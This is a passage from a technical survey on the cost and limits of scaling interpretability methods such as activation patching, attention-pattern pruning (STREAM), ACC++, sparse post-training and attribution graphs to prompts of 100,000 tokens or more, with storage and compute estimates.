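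Changing a fact consistently throughout a long document, without changing the number of tokens, can mean rewriting many passages. For example, a report that places a company in Texas may also mention its office in Austin and the state's tax rules. If the researcher changes only "Texas", the document contradicts itself, and the patching results partly reflect how the model handles the contradiction. All activations before the first changed token are identical in the two runs, so patching them has no effect and the researcher can skip those positions.

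Researchers can avoid writing a second document in several ways. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* adds random noise to the token vectors, which keeps all positions aligned but gives the model input unlike any real text. For the pronoun task, Haklay and colleagues replaced activations with averages over 16 examples, because each choice of altered prompt would have isolated a different part of the circuit. CircuitKIT also includes two methods that need only the original prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that patching results depend on how the researcher alters the input.

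Published patching experiments on prompts of more than 10,000 tokens are hard to find. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) patched Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. They scattered short records through a long passage and asked the models to count them. To make the altered prompt, they replaced each record with ordinary text of the same length.

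They then restored the original activations at all the record positions together, one layer at a time. This takes 36 patched runs per prompt for Qwen3-8B, compared with 360,000 for a full sweep. When the models answered directly, restoring the records in the first layer removed about half of the counting error. The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen and layer 18 in Gemma, which suggests that the information had already moved to other positions.

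The researchers disabled 32 retrieval heads in Qwen at the position where it gives its answer. This changed the count by 55% on average, compared with 4% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The experiment shows that patching can work at this length, but the researchers had placed the records themselves, so they knew where to look.

### When the same fact occurs many times

Long documents often repeat important facts. Suppose a contract states a price on three pages and the model can read it from any of them. Overwriting the activations at one mention may have no effect because the model uses the other two, so a researcher who patches each position in turn could conclude that none of the three matters. Patching in the other direction can help. If the altered contract has a different price on all three pages, restoring the original activations at one mention may be enough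 to shift the answer, although the other two mentions still conflict with it.

Shan and colleagues found a clear case of the same information being in two places. When the models reasoned step by step, they listed the records before giving a total. After Qwen had written its list, erasing the activations at the original records left accuracy at 97%, while erasing those at the list reduced it to 1%. The answer came from the original records, but patching their positions at that stage would not have shown this.

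Models also have backups within a single position. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of layers that have to process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. For most of the facts they tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, at least one other set also worked. Disabling one set therefore doesn't show that the model depends on it, even when the name appears only once.

Attribution patching has the same weakness. If two intact mentions are enough to determine the answer, a small change to the third barely affects the output, so the gradient there is small. EAP-IG may do better because it moves all the changed tokens together from the altered version to the original and measures the gradient along the way.

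The most direct test is to patch several mentions at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) similarly notes that, in written reasoning, patching a single token may miss the role of the whole passage. Ten mentions have 1,023 possible combinations, and testing them all would take 2.4 H100 hours per layer at 100,000 tokens. Listing the mentions is harder, because a paraphrase the researcher overlooks can keep the answer the same.

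## Storing and pruning attention patterns

Attention patterns can help researchers find relevant passages they missed by eye, and then patch only the positions with large weights. But the full set of patterns for a long prompt is very large, so researchers have to decide which parts to keep.

### The size of a full set

One head's pattern has T² cells and takes 2T² bytes at 2 bytes per cell. At 100,000 tokens, that is 20 GB per head, or about 20 TB for the example model's 1,024 heads.

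| What is stored for the example model | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head's pattern | 2 MB | 20 GB | 2 TB |
| All 1,024 patterns | 2 GB | 20 TB | 2,048 TB |
| Averages over blocks of 32 by 32 tokens, all heads | 2 MB | 20 GB | 2 TB |
| The last token's row only, all heads | 2 MB | 205 MB | 2 GB |

Storing only the cells on and below the diagonal cuts the space needed for attention patterns in half. Even then, the patterns take up more space than the residual stream of all layers once the prompt is longer than 256 tokens.

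Rosser and colleagues also calculate 20 GB per head for 100,000 tokens. They give a total of 3.84 TB for Gemma 3 4B, which they say has 34 layers with 8 heads each. But those figures multiply to 5.44 TB, and 3.84 TB would be correct for a model with 24 such layers.

Even 5.44 TB is an overestimate for this model. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that five out of six layers in Gemma 3 models use a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the latest 1,024 tokens. If five of the 34 layers attend to the whole prompt, their patterns take up 800 GB and those of the other 29 layers add 48 GB, for a total of about 0.85 TB, roughly a sixth of the original estimate. Longer prompts wouldn't increase this ratio much, because the patterns of the five global layers still grow with T².

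Many questions don't require every attention pattern in full. To see where the last token attended, a program needs only the last row of each pattern, which is small even at a million tokens. It can compute any other row later from the stored queries and keys. However, the last row shows only the final step in how information reached the last token. In the counting experiment by Shan and colleagues, much of the information had already moved from the original records to intermediate positions before the model answered. Tracing it back requires computing the rows for those positions too, and their number can multiply with every layer.

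### How STREAM prunes a pattern

Rosser and colleagues' STREAM algorithm estimates which parts of an attention pattern matter without computing the whole pattern. It adapts hierarchically pruned attention (HiP), a technique for making models faster.

The program divides the prompt into blocks of, say, 32 tokens, roughly a sentence. For each block of queries, it keeps k blocks of keys. For example, for the last block of queries in a 100,000-token prompt, with k set to 25, it cuts the prompt into 25 stretches of 4,000 tokens and splits each stretch in two. For each of the resulting 50 pieces, it finds the highest score between any key in the piece's first block and any of the queries. It keeps the 25 pieces with the highest scores, splits them again, and continues until each piece is a single block. For queries earlier in the prompt, it ignores pieces that contain only later tokens.

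This takes seven rounds and scores 350 of the 3,125 blocks. A million-token prompt would need 11 rounds, scoring 550 of 31,250 blocks. For a fixed k, the time grows with T log T, because the number of query blocks grows with T and the number of rounds with log T. The resulting mask lists k key blocks for every query block, so its size grows only with T.

The program chooses k by binary search. It runs the model with the masks applied and finds the smallest k for which the next two tokens are the same as the unpruned model's. The search takes about log₂ k runs, each less than twice as long as an ordinary run. The first three layers keep their full attention because pruning them harms the model much more than pruning later layers. Saving the patterns of those three layers as well would take about 2 TB for the example model at 100,000 tokens.

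Rosser and colleagues measured memory and running time at several prompt lengths. A straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in memory, but the T log T curve accounted for only 73% of the variation in time. They report that the masks for reasoning texts take up 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full patterns. Removing 99% of the links would alone reduce memory by only a factor of 100. Most of the remaining reduction comes from recording each block of 32 × 32 links as a single entry.

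### Reasoning traces and needles

The first experiment used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Rosser and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 500 mathematics problems and picked ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They were looking for thought anchors, Bogdan and colleagues' term for steps that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. To find them, they searched for receiver heads, which are attention heads where later text attends to a few passages much more than to all the others.

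On reasoning traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, STREAM removed 97% to 99% of the links without changing the next two tokens. The passages that stood out in the full patterns also stood out in the pruned ones.

GPT-4o then labelled each 32-token chunk by its role in the reasoning, in traces of up to 20,000 tokens. The problem statement and the final answer consistently received the most attention. This may be mostly because of their position rather than their content, since many heads put a lot of weight on the first tokens of any text (an attention sink), and tokens also attend strongly to their neighbours, which favours the end. Planning, doubts and self-checking also received a lot of attention in longer traces, as did calculation in shorter ones.

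The second experiment used Gemma 3 1B and needle-in-a-haystack prompts of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. This time, k was the smallest value at which the model still produced two consecutive tokens of the needle. STREAM discarded 90% to 96% of the links, and the needle's column remained clearly visible in the pruned pattern.

On one prompt of 1,000 tokens, with the needle in the middle, retrieval worked with k = 6 and failed with k = 3. Subtracting the k = 3 masks from the k = 6 masks left the links that allowed retrieval to work. They formed two routes from the needle to the output, one through the blocks just after the middle of the prompt and one through the last few blocks.

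On these numbers, k seems to grow much more slowly than the prompt length. It is 6 blocks at 1,000 tokens, and keeping 4% of the links at 20,000 tokens corresponds to a k of about 12 if the percentage refers to the lower half of the pattern, or 25 if it refers to the whole square. That is a two- to fourfold increase for a prompt 20 times as long. The running time would therefore grow somewhat faster than T log T, but much more slowly than T².

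### Limits of pruning

At some settings, STREAM failed to preserve retrieval in prompts of more than 8,000 tokens, particularly when the needle was late in the text. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the fixed k. A query near the start has few earlier blocks and may keep them all, while a query at token 100,000 keeps 25 of 3,125. They suggest varying k with position. It is unclear how heavy the pruning was when retrieval failed, because they describe a higher value of their pruning setting as heavier pruning, but in their formula a higher value gives a larger k, which keeps more blocks.

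The search can also discard a piece of the prompt whose only relevant sentence comes late, because it evaluates each piece by its first block. With k at 25, the first round on a million-token prompt evaluates each 20,000-token stretch by its first 32 tokens. This should work when neighbouring passages are similar, but it could miss an isolated fact in an unrelated document, which a long-context researcher may need to find.

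The two-token test is lenient for reasoning traces. The next two tokens often follow from the previous sentence, so a mask can pass even if it has lost the distant passages that the rest of the argument depends on. However, once two tokens matched, the model typically reproduced the entire output at any higher k. The needle experiment is a more convincing test of whether a mask keeps distant passages, because the model can't predict the needle from nearby text.

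Which heads were receiver heads changed with the length of the trace, and they were harder to find in longer traces. A researcher therefore can't pick a head on short texts and assume it plays the same role in long ones.

STREAM covers attention but not the MLPs, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for it. A large attention weight doesn't imply a large effect, as attention sinks show. STREAM may be most useful for narrowing down the candidates for patching. If it keeps 25 blocks for one head's last query block, patching each of them in every layer of the example model takes 800 runs, or about 2 H100 hours at 100,000 tokens.

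Rosser and colleagues tested STREAM on at most 20,000 tokens, although they present it as a method for million-token contexts. They also acknowledge that the real validation would be a new discovery made with it.

Research on making models faster provides better evidence about longer prompts. Nawrot and colleagues tested six pruning methods, not including HiP, on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. They removed up to 95% of the links and measured accuracy on nine tasks. Accuracy held up under heavier pruning on longer prompts, which fits the slow growth of k in the needle experiment.

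The results depended on the task, however. While a model was reading the prompt, neither selecting whole blocks, as STREAM does, nor selecting columns and diagonals of the pattern worked well on every task. Some tasks require a few facts from a long text. Others, such as listing the chapters of a story in which nobody buys anything, depend on nearly all of it. For a question like that, there may be no small set of blocks that explains the answer, and STREAM's published tests don't include such a question.

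### Tracing why a head attends to a token

A mask shows where a head attended but not why. Attribution graphs don't explain this either, because they hold attention fixed. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses ACC++ to trace the causes of individual attention links. ACC++ needs one forward pass and no patching, replacement model or altered prompt.

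Suppose a head at a token with residual stream vector a attends to an earlier token with vector b. Apart from scaling and an adjustment for position, the score is aᵀΩb, where the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ with strengths σₖ, which turns the score into

Σ σₖ(aᵀuₖ)(vₖᵀb).

A term is large when a points along uₖ and b points along vₖ. The vector a is also a sum, since every earlier head and MLP has added something to it. ACC++ treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by integrated gradients. Starting with the highest, it removes them one by one until the attention weight drops below a threshold, and it takes the removed signals as the explanation of the link.

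The program does the same for the signals at the earlier tokens, which compete for the head's attention. It then repeats the analysis on the heads that wrote these signals, to find why they attended where they did, and continues until it has a circuit for the whole prompt.

In GPT-2 Small, this revealed a difference that a list of important heads would not have shown. On the IOI task, the same head copies the recipient's name in both word orders. When the recipient is the second person named, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the recipient is named first, the copying head relies on vaguer signals about sentence structure.

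ACC++ also produces much smaller graphs than its predecessor, ACC. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of edges fell from 7,086 to 215. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fit the signal's strongest examples better than random text. The descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 2B is by far the largest of the three, but three models are too few to be sure that the share falls with model size.

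The other tasks were completing a range of years, choosing a pronoun, and IOI in four languages on the multilingual model mGPT. All of these use prompts of about one or two sentences. ACC++ would have problems on long prompts for at least two reasons.

One problem is the size of the calculation. For each link, the program builds a table with a row for every candidate signal and a column for every available token. The last layer of the example model has 1,024 earlier components and 128 directions per head, which makes about 131,000 candidates. The table takes up 5 MB for a prompt of 20 tokens and 26 GB for one of 100,000. The program could process the table in pieces, but it would have to do so for every link it traces.

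The threshold is probably a bigger problem. Franco and colleagues set it at 1.5 to 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, because the distribution of attention weights on their short prompts bends in that range. With 100,000 tokens, the upper value gives a threshold of 0.0025%, which as many as 40,000 tokens in one row could exceed. If a head gives 90% of its attention to a single token, the program has to remove signals until that share has fallen 36,000-fold, and those signals could include many that hardly matter. Franco and colleagues leave a better rule for future work. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

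### Training a model to use fewer links

Another option is to change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) add a gate to each attention link that multiplies the link's weight by 1 or 0. They then continue training the pretrained model with a penalty on open gates. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically to keep prediction error close to a set limit.

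After extra training on sequences of 64 tokens, GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its links, or fewer than ten per head in an entire sequence. OLMo-7B, trained on sequences of 512 tokens, kept 0.44%. The prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. The extra training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100.

Circuits were much smaller in the sparse models. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse model, compared with 61 in the original, to account for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer on a letter-copying task. Across their tasks, the circuits in the sparse models had 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

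They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and examined which heads carry each edge of an attribution graph. Carrying an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads on average in the sparse model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of the features for "large" on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. Computing which heads and token pairs carry the edges of one graph took minutes instead of hours, because the program can skip all closed links.

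Draye and colleagues argue against imposing a fixed k on a finished model, as STREAM does, because this breaks the model's performance. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because STREAM kept 1% to 10% of the links in its experiments and had to preserve only two tokens, while post-training keeps well under 1% and has to preserve the model's predictions in general.

They ran one test on longer text, using Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. After training on 5 billion tokens, the model used about 0.4% of its attention links and passed a needle-in-a-haystack retrieval test 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with ordinary attention. This is encouraging, but they tested only retrieval and didn't look for circuits at this length. They describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

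The main drawback is that the sparse model works differently from the original. On two tasks in GPT-2, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions. The overlap between individual links was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted the model to reorganise its computation, but a circuit found in the sparse version is therefore weak evidence about the original. The method is most useful to a developer who is willing to deploy the sparse model.

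### Models that select tokens themselves

Several recent models already restrict attention in normal use to save computation. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small component, the lightning indexer, scores all earlier tokens for each query, and the attention heads attend only to those with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) uses 2,048 tokens per query. The indexer's computation still grows with T², as Nawrot and colleagues point out, but it takes less computation than full attention because it uses much smaller vectors.

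According to *Trace as State* (2026), GLM-5.2, which accepts a million tokens, uses this design. Qwen 3.7 Max instead combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry a fixed-size memory through the text. Those layers have no attention pattern, so the methods in this section don't apply to them.

An indexer's selection is more trustworthy than a mask from STREAM because the indexer is part of the model. If the indexer leaves out a token, that token has no direct effect on the query through that layer's attention. A token that STREAM prunes may have had an effect too small to change the next two words.

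The table compares how much space the example model would need with each approach, assuming 4 bytes for each index and 2 bytes for each weight. All the heads in a layer share the indexer's selection, so the program has to store it only once per layer.

| What is stored, all 1,024 heads | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full patterns | 20 TB | 2,048 TB |
| 2,048 selected tokens per query, with weights | 446 GB | 4.5 TB |
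| 0.4% of links after sparse post-training, with weights | 123 GB | 12 TB |
| STREAM masks with 25 blocks per query block, no weights | 0.3 GB | 3.2 GB |

Post-training needs less space than the indexer at 100,000 tokens but more at a million, because it keeps a fixed percentage of the links, and the number of links grows with T². Nobody has shown that the percentage stays at 0.4% on such long prompts.

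*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models that also compress the text. Both have windows of a million tokens and alternate between two forms of attention. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries. Each query then attends to a few selected entries and the most recent uncompressed tokens. Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry, and each query attends to all the entries.

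*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has 41 global attention layers. Of these, 21 select 512 entries per query, and the other 20 are heavily compressed, reading a cache with one entry for every 128 tokens. At a million tokens, the weights of one head take up about 1 GB in a layer that selects and 16 GB in a heavily compressed one, compared with 2 TB for a full pattern. But a large weight in a heavily compressed layer only shows which 128-token passage mattered, not which word in it.

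The design by Wang and colleagues offers a finer view. It arranges the prompt in a tree, with one summary for every 16 tokens, one for every 16 of those summaries, and so on. For each query, the search starts at the top and opens the most relevant branches, much as in STREAM, but branches are chosen using learned summaries instead of their first blocks. The query also attends to the summaries of unopened branches. In a million-token prompt, each query reads at most 4,096 individual tokens. From the weights on the summaries, a researcher can see how much the query drew on the rest of the prompt, in passages of 16 or 256 tokens.

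In *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), the indexer chose tokens from the needle far more often than from distracting lines, especially the tokens that held the key and the answer. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that all heads selected nearby text and the start of the prompt, while different groups of heads selected different distant positions. In two examples from *LISA* (2026), most of the selected tokens were recent ones, and punctuation and attention sinks made up much of the rest. A long list of selected tokens may therefore contain only a few that carry relevant content, and a researcher still has to find them.

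Selection also complicates the methods in earlier sections. Swapping an activation can change which tokens the indexer selects. Activation patching includes this effect, but attribution patching misses it, because a tiny change normally leaves the selection unchanged, so the gradient through it is zero. Explaining why a head attended to a token now also involves explaining the indexer's selection, and sometimes that indexer is in another layer. In LongCat's model, for example, layer 27 reuses the selection from layer 26.

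DeepSeek-V4 also has several parallel residual stream vectors at each position instead of one, and every layer mixes them with weights that depend on the input. ACC++ would need to be adapted because it relies on a plain sum of component outputs. The model's size is another obstacle for academic groups. Even DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as the example model, and *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* ran it on two B200s, which are newer and larger Nvidia GPUs than the H100.

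## Building attribution graphs

Attribution graphs trace how the features active on one prompt lead to one output, as in the basketball example. They take the attention patterns as given, which avoids most of the computation needed to analyse attention. A long prompt has more active features, and each one takes longer to trace.

### A linear copy of the model

Ameisen and colleagues start by building a local replacement model, a copy of the language model that is valid for only one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the steps. The program runs the model on the prompt and replaces each MLP with its transcoder. At every layer and position, it adds the reconstruction error back as a constant, so the copy produces exactly the same output as the original. It also holds the attention patterns and normalization divisors constant, which makes the direct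 effects between features linear.

An exact match on one prompt doesn't guarantee that the copy works the same way as the model. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

The graph has four types of node: prompt tokens, active features, reconstruction errors and possible next tokens. A feature that is active at ten positions has ten nodes, and each layer has one error node per position. Hanna and Ameisen add up to ten next tokens, starting with the most likely, until they cover 95% of the probability. Prompt-token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path that leads back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

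### One backward pass per target

With per-layer transcoders, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · dₛᵀ J eₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of the source, dₛ is its decoder vector and eₜ is the encoder vector of the target. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change to the residual stream at the source's layer and position reaches the target's layer and position while the attention patterns and divisors stay fixed. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers, so its edge is the sum of one such term for each layer between source and target.

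J adds up every route from source to target. A vector can stay in the residual stream at its own position, or an attention head can move it to a later position, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's value and output matrices. Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 4, and a head at "of" attends to "Jordan" with a weight of 0.6. If the product of the decoder vector, the head's matrices and the encoder vector of a basketball feature is 0.5, this route adds 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 to the input of the basketball feature. Other routes pass through several heads and can stop at any position in between, so the number of routes grows quickly with prompt length.

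The program computes the edges into a target without listing the routes. It runs one backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector, which gives J eₜ for every earlier layer and position. For each edge, it takes the dot product of J eₜ with the source's decoder vector and multiplies the result by the source's activation. Each pass gives only the edges into one target, so a complete graph requires a pass for every feature node and every output node.

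Ameisen and colleagues note that the compute needed to build a graph grows linearly with the number of active features, and that most of it goes to the backward passes. Each backward pass also takes more compute on a longer prompt.

### Growth with prompt length

In the example model, each token adds 100 feature nodes, 32 error nodes and one token node. The graph for a 100,000-token prompt therefore has 13.3 million nodes, of which 10 million are feature nodes. Real graphs may be larger. The largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained averaged 88 active features per token for the 18-layer model and 235 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

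Edges run only from lower layers to higher ones, and only to the same position or a later one. About a quarter of all source-target pairs meet both conditions, which leaves roughly 32 trillion possible edges at 100,000 tokens. This number grows with the square of the prompt length.

Each backward pass takes less computation than the one in attribution patching, because the gradient stops at the MLPs and follows only the values through attention. For a target at position t in a model of width d, each layer below the target takes about 4d²t operations for the value and output matrices and dt² for moving gradients between positions. At 100,000 tokens, a pass from the last token in the top layer takes about 3 seconds on an H100. Averaged over all features, a pass takes about half a second.

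The edge matrix in the table has a row for each target and a column for each node, with 4 bytes per entry. The table's last column is for graphs limited to 7,500 target features, a common setting.

| Prompt length | Feature nodes | All nodes | H100 time, all targets | Edge matrix, all targets | Edge matrix, 7,500 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6,400 | 8,500 | under a second | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
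| 1,000 | 100,000 | 133,000 | 2 minutes | 53 GB | 4 GB |
| 100,000 | 10 million | 13.3 million | 1,500 hours | 530 TB | 400 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 133 million | 1.2 million hours | 53,000 TB | 4 TB |

The number of passes grows with the prompt length T, and the computation per pass grows somewhere between T and T², so total computation grows somewhere between T² and T³. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens increases total computation about 48,000-fold.

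At 100,000 tokens, 1,500 hours is less than a full patching sweep would take, and an organisation with a few hundred GPUs could manage it. Storing 530 TB for a single explanation is harder to justify. Omitting the entries that can't be edges would still leave about 130 TB.

The backward passes also need memory. Version 0.5.0 of the circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues runs 256 of them at a time by default. At 100,000 tokens, their gradients would take up 210 GB in each layer, so the batches would have to be much smaller.

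### Pruning by influence

Even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges, which are too dense to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graphs, starting by computing an influence score for each node. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so the shares for each target add up to 1. If a basketball feature supplies 60% of the input to the output "basketball", and a "Michael Jordan" feature supplies half of the input to the basketball feature, the Jordan feature has an influence of 30% along this path.

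If A is the matrix of these shares, the matrix of influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. The score of a node is its influence on each output token, averaged using the probabilities of the tokens as weights.

The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's score, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for 98% of the total edge score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, though the reduction depends on prompt length. For one acronym-completion prompt, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

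The pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published inverts I − A, a matrix with a row and a column for every node. At 100,000 tokens, that matrix would take up about 700 TB, and inverting it would take roughly 2,600 H100 hours. Because the graph has no loops, a program can instead start at the outputs and work down through the layers, but it still has to use every edge once.

To check whether influence scores reflect real effects, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The scores predicted the change in output better than the features' activations or their direct edges to the output. For pairs of features, influence and actual effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. These are good results, but the prompts were short and the attention patterns stayed fixed during the tests.

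Using absolute values could distort the scores on long prompts. Suppose a feature receives 10 million tiny edges with an average size of 0.0001, half of them positive and half negative. They nearly cancel, so they hardly affect the feature, but their absolute values add up to 1,000. That total could easily exceed the combined size of the few large edges that determine whether the feature is active, in which case the program would attribute most of the influence to background text.

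A percentage threshold would then keep far too many nodes. If 1,000 nodes have half of the influence at 100,000 tokens and the other 13.3 million share the rest equally, reaching 80% requires about 8 million nodes, while reaching 50% requires only 1,000. Researchers working on long prompts should probably check how the influence is distributed before choosing a threshold.

### Expanding the most influential nodes first

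For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues build only part of the graph before pruning it. The program first computes the edges into the output nodes and ranks the features by estimated influence. It then runs backward passes from the top-ranked features, updates the ranking, and repeats these two steps until it has explored a set number of features. Until the program explores a feature, it counts that feature as an error because the feature's inputs are unknown.

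Hanna and Ameisen stop after 7,500 features, which is also the default in circuit-tracer. They stop there because they consider the remaining features unlikely to be important and because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. In the example model, this cap covers every feature in prompts of up to 75 tokens, but only 7.5% of the features at 1,000 tokens and less than 0.1% at 100,000. With 235 active features per token, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, it would cover every feature only up to 31 tokens.

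The cap keeps the computing time manageable. At 100,000 tokens, 7,500 passes take about an hour if the targets are typical features and about 6 hours if they are all near the output. The edge matrix still takes up 400 GB, because any of the 13.3 million nodes can be a source for an explored feature.

Hanna and colleagues also warn that the matrix becomes too large as prompts get longer. Removing the unexplored features at the end of the search leaves 3.3 million nodes, almost all of them error nodes. A square matrix for these would take 44 TB, even though more than 99% of its rows would be empty. Storing only the 1,000 largest edges into each explored feature, along with the sum of the others, would take about 60 MB.

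A limit of 7,500 features may well be enough when influence is concentrated, as when the answer comes from one sentence. But a summary of a long report may depend a little on every page. Suppose 10,000 features spread throughout the report each supply 0.005% of the input to an output, and 7,500 other features each supply slightly more. The search could reach its limit with the 7,500 stronger features and omit the other 10,000, leaving half of the input unexplained.

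The search could also miss an important cause further back. If the title of the report helped activate all 10,000 unexplored features, it may have had more influence on the summary than any other part of the text. But the search counts only influence that passes through explored features, so the title could get a low score and never be explored.

The researcher would at least know that something was missing. The edges into an explored node add up to its input, so the program can calculate how much of that input came from unexplored features. This shows when 7,500 is too low, but not whether the unexplored features have a common cause.

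### Limits in practice

Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Their library is also available through Neuronpedia, a website where users can make graphs without writing code. In August 2025, the site limited prompts for Qwen3-4B to 64 tokens. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced plans to raise this limit after the site adopted some memory improvements. The site also added horizontal scrolling for prompts longer than 16 tokens because the display was getting crowded.

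Hanna and Ameisen report that making a graph takes from a few seconds for Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two for Qwen3-14B. Their prompts were short, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". For a prompt of about 40 tokens, the method used for the table gives an estimate of less than a second, even for the 14B model. The difference is probably due to loading data and to small calculations that leave most of the GPU idle. These overheads should matter less on long prompts, but the times in the table are still best read as minimums.

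Projects that need many graphs have also restricted prompt length. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made a graph for each line of code that Gemma 2 2B wrote, about 8,000 in all, and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the line was correct. They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, perhaps 140 tokens, and capped each graph at 8,192 features. They say the main limitation of their approach is the computing needed to build the graphs.

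For Python, the classifier gave a wrong line a higher error score than a correct line 80% of the time. Methods based on the model's output probabilities did little better than chance. However, prompt length may explain part of this result. Under the labelling rules, every line after the first mistake counted as wrong, so wrong lines tended to come later and have longer prompts. Longer prompts have more active features, and the number of active features was one of the classifier's inputs. Any comparison between graphs has to account for this effect when prompts differ in length.

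### Graphs made of neurons

A researcher can also build a graph from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same depth and width as the example model. One backward pass gives every neuron at every position a score, which is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output. The program keeps neurons that account for more than 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely tokens, and computes edges only between those neurons.

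The gradients come from RelP, a method that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. It also blocks gradients through the queries and keys, as transcoder graphs do. The graph has no error nodes because it uses the model's own neurons, so there is no reconstruction error.

Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition prompts in about 6 hours on four H100s, or roughly 9 GPU seconds per prompt. The approach should scale better than a full transcoder graph because the first pass narrows down the candidates before computing any edges. If 1,000 neurons meet the threshold in a 100,000-token prompt, finding their edges takes 1,000 passes of at most about 3 seconds each, or less than an hour.

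The fixed threshold has the same weakness as the capped search. If 10,000 neurons each contribute 0.005% of the output score, they make up half the score together, but the graph contains none of them because each falls below the 0.5% threshold.

Researchers disagree about how well neurons work as nodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried keeping only strongly active neurons and found that transcoders were substantially better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues had earlier found that neuron circuits needed about as few nodes as SAE circuits. The two groups calculated the scores differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

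Limiting edges to nearby tokens would be an easy way to save computation, but it would miss important edges even in a 128-token text. Arora and colleagues took neurons from every layer of the Llama model and measured how much each token in a text of that length contributed to their activity. The eight most recent tokens explained the activity well only in the first three layers. In higher layers, more of the input came from further back. Much of it came from a marker at the start of the text, probably an attention sink, but the pattern remained when they excluded the marker.

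### Reading a graph

After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that understanding one takes considerable time and effort. A researcher has to look at example texts for each feature, decide what it represents, and group features that have the same role. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but all helped produce the letter D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all their cases.

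They give no figures for reading time, but at a rough estimate of one minute per node, a graph with 300 nodes takes 5 hours to read. If pruning at 100,000 tokens also left a tenth of all nodes, 1.3 million would remain, and reading them would take one person about 11 years of full-time work. A graph for a long prompt is therefore useful only if a small part of it explains the output or if software does most of the reading.

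Per-layer transcoders make attribution graphs harder to read. The average path from a token to the output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders, compared with 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer graph replaced them with features in the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, although the model may use the longer chain.

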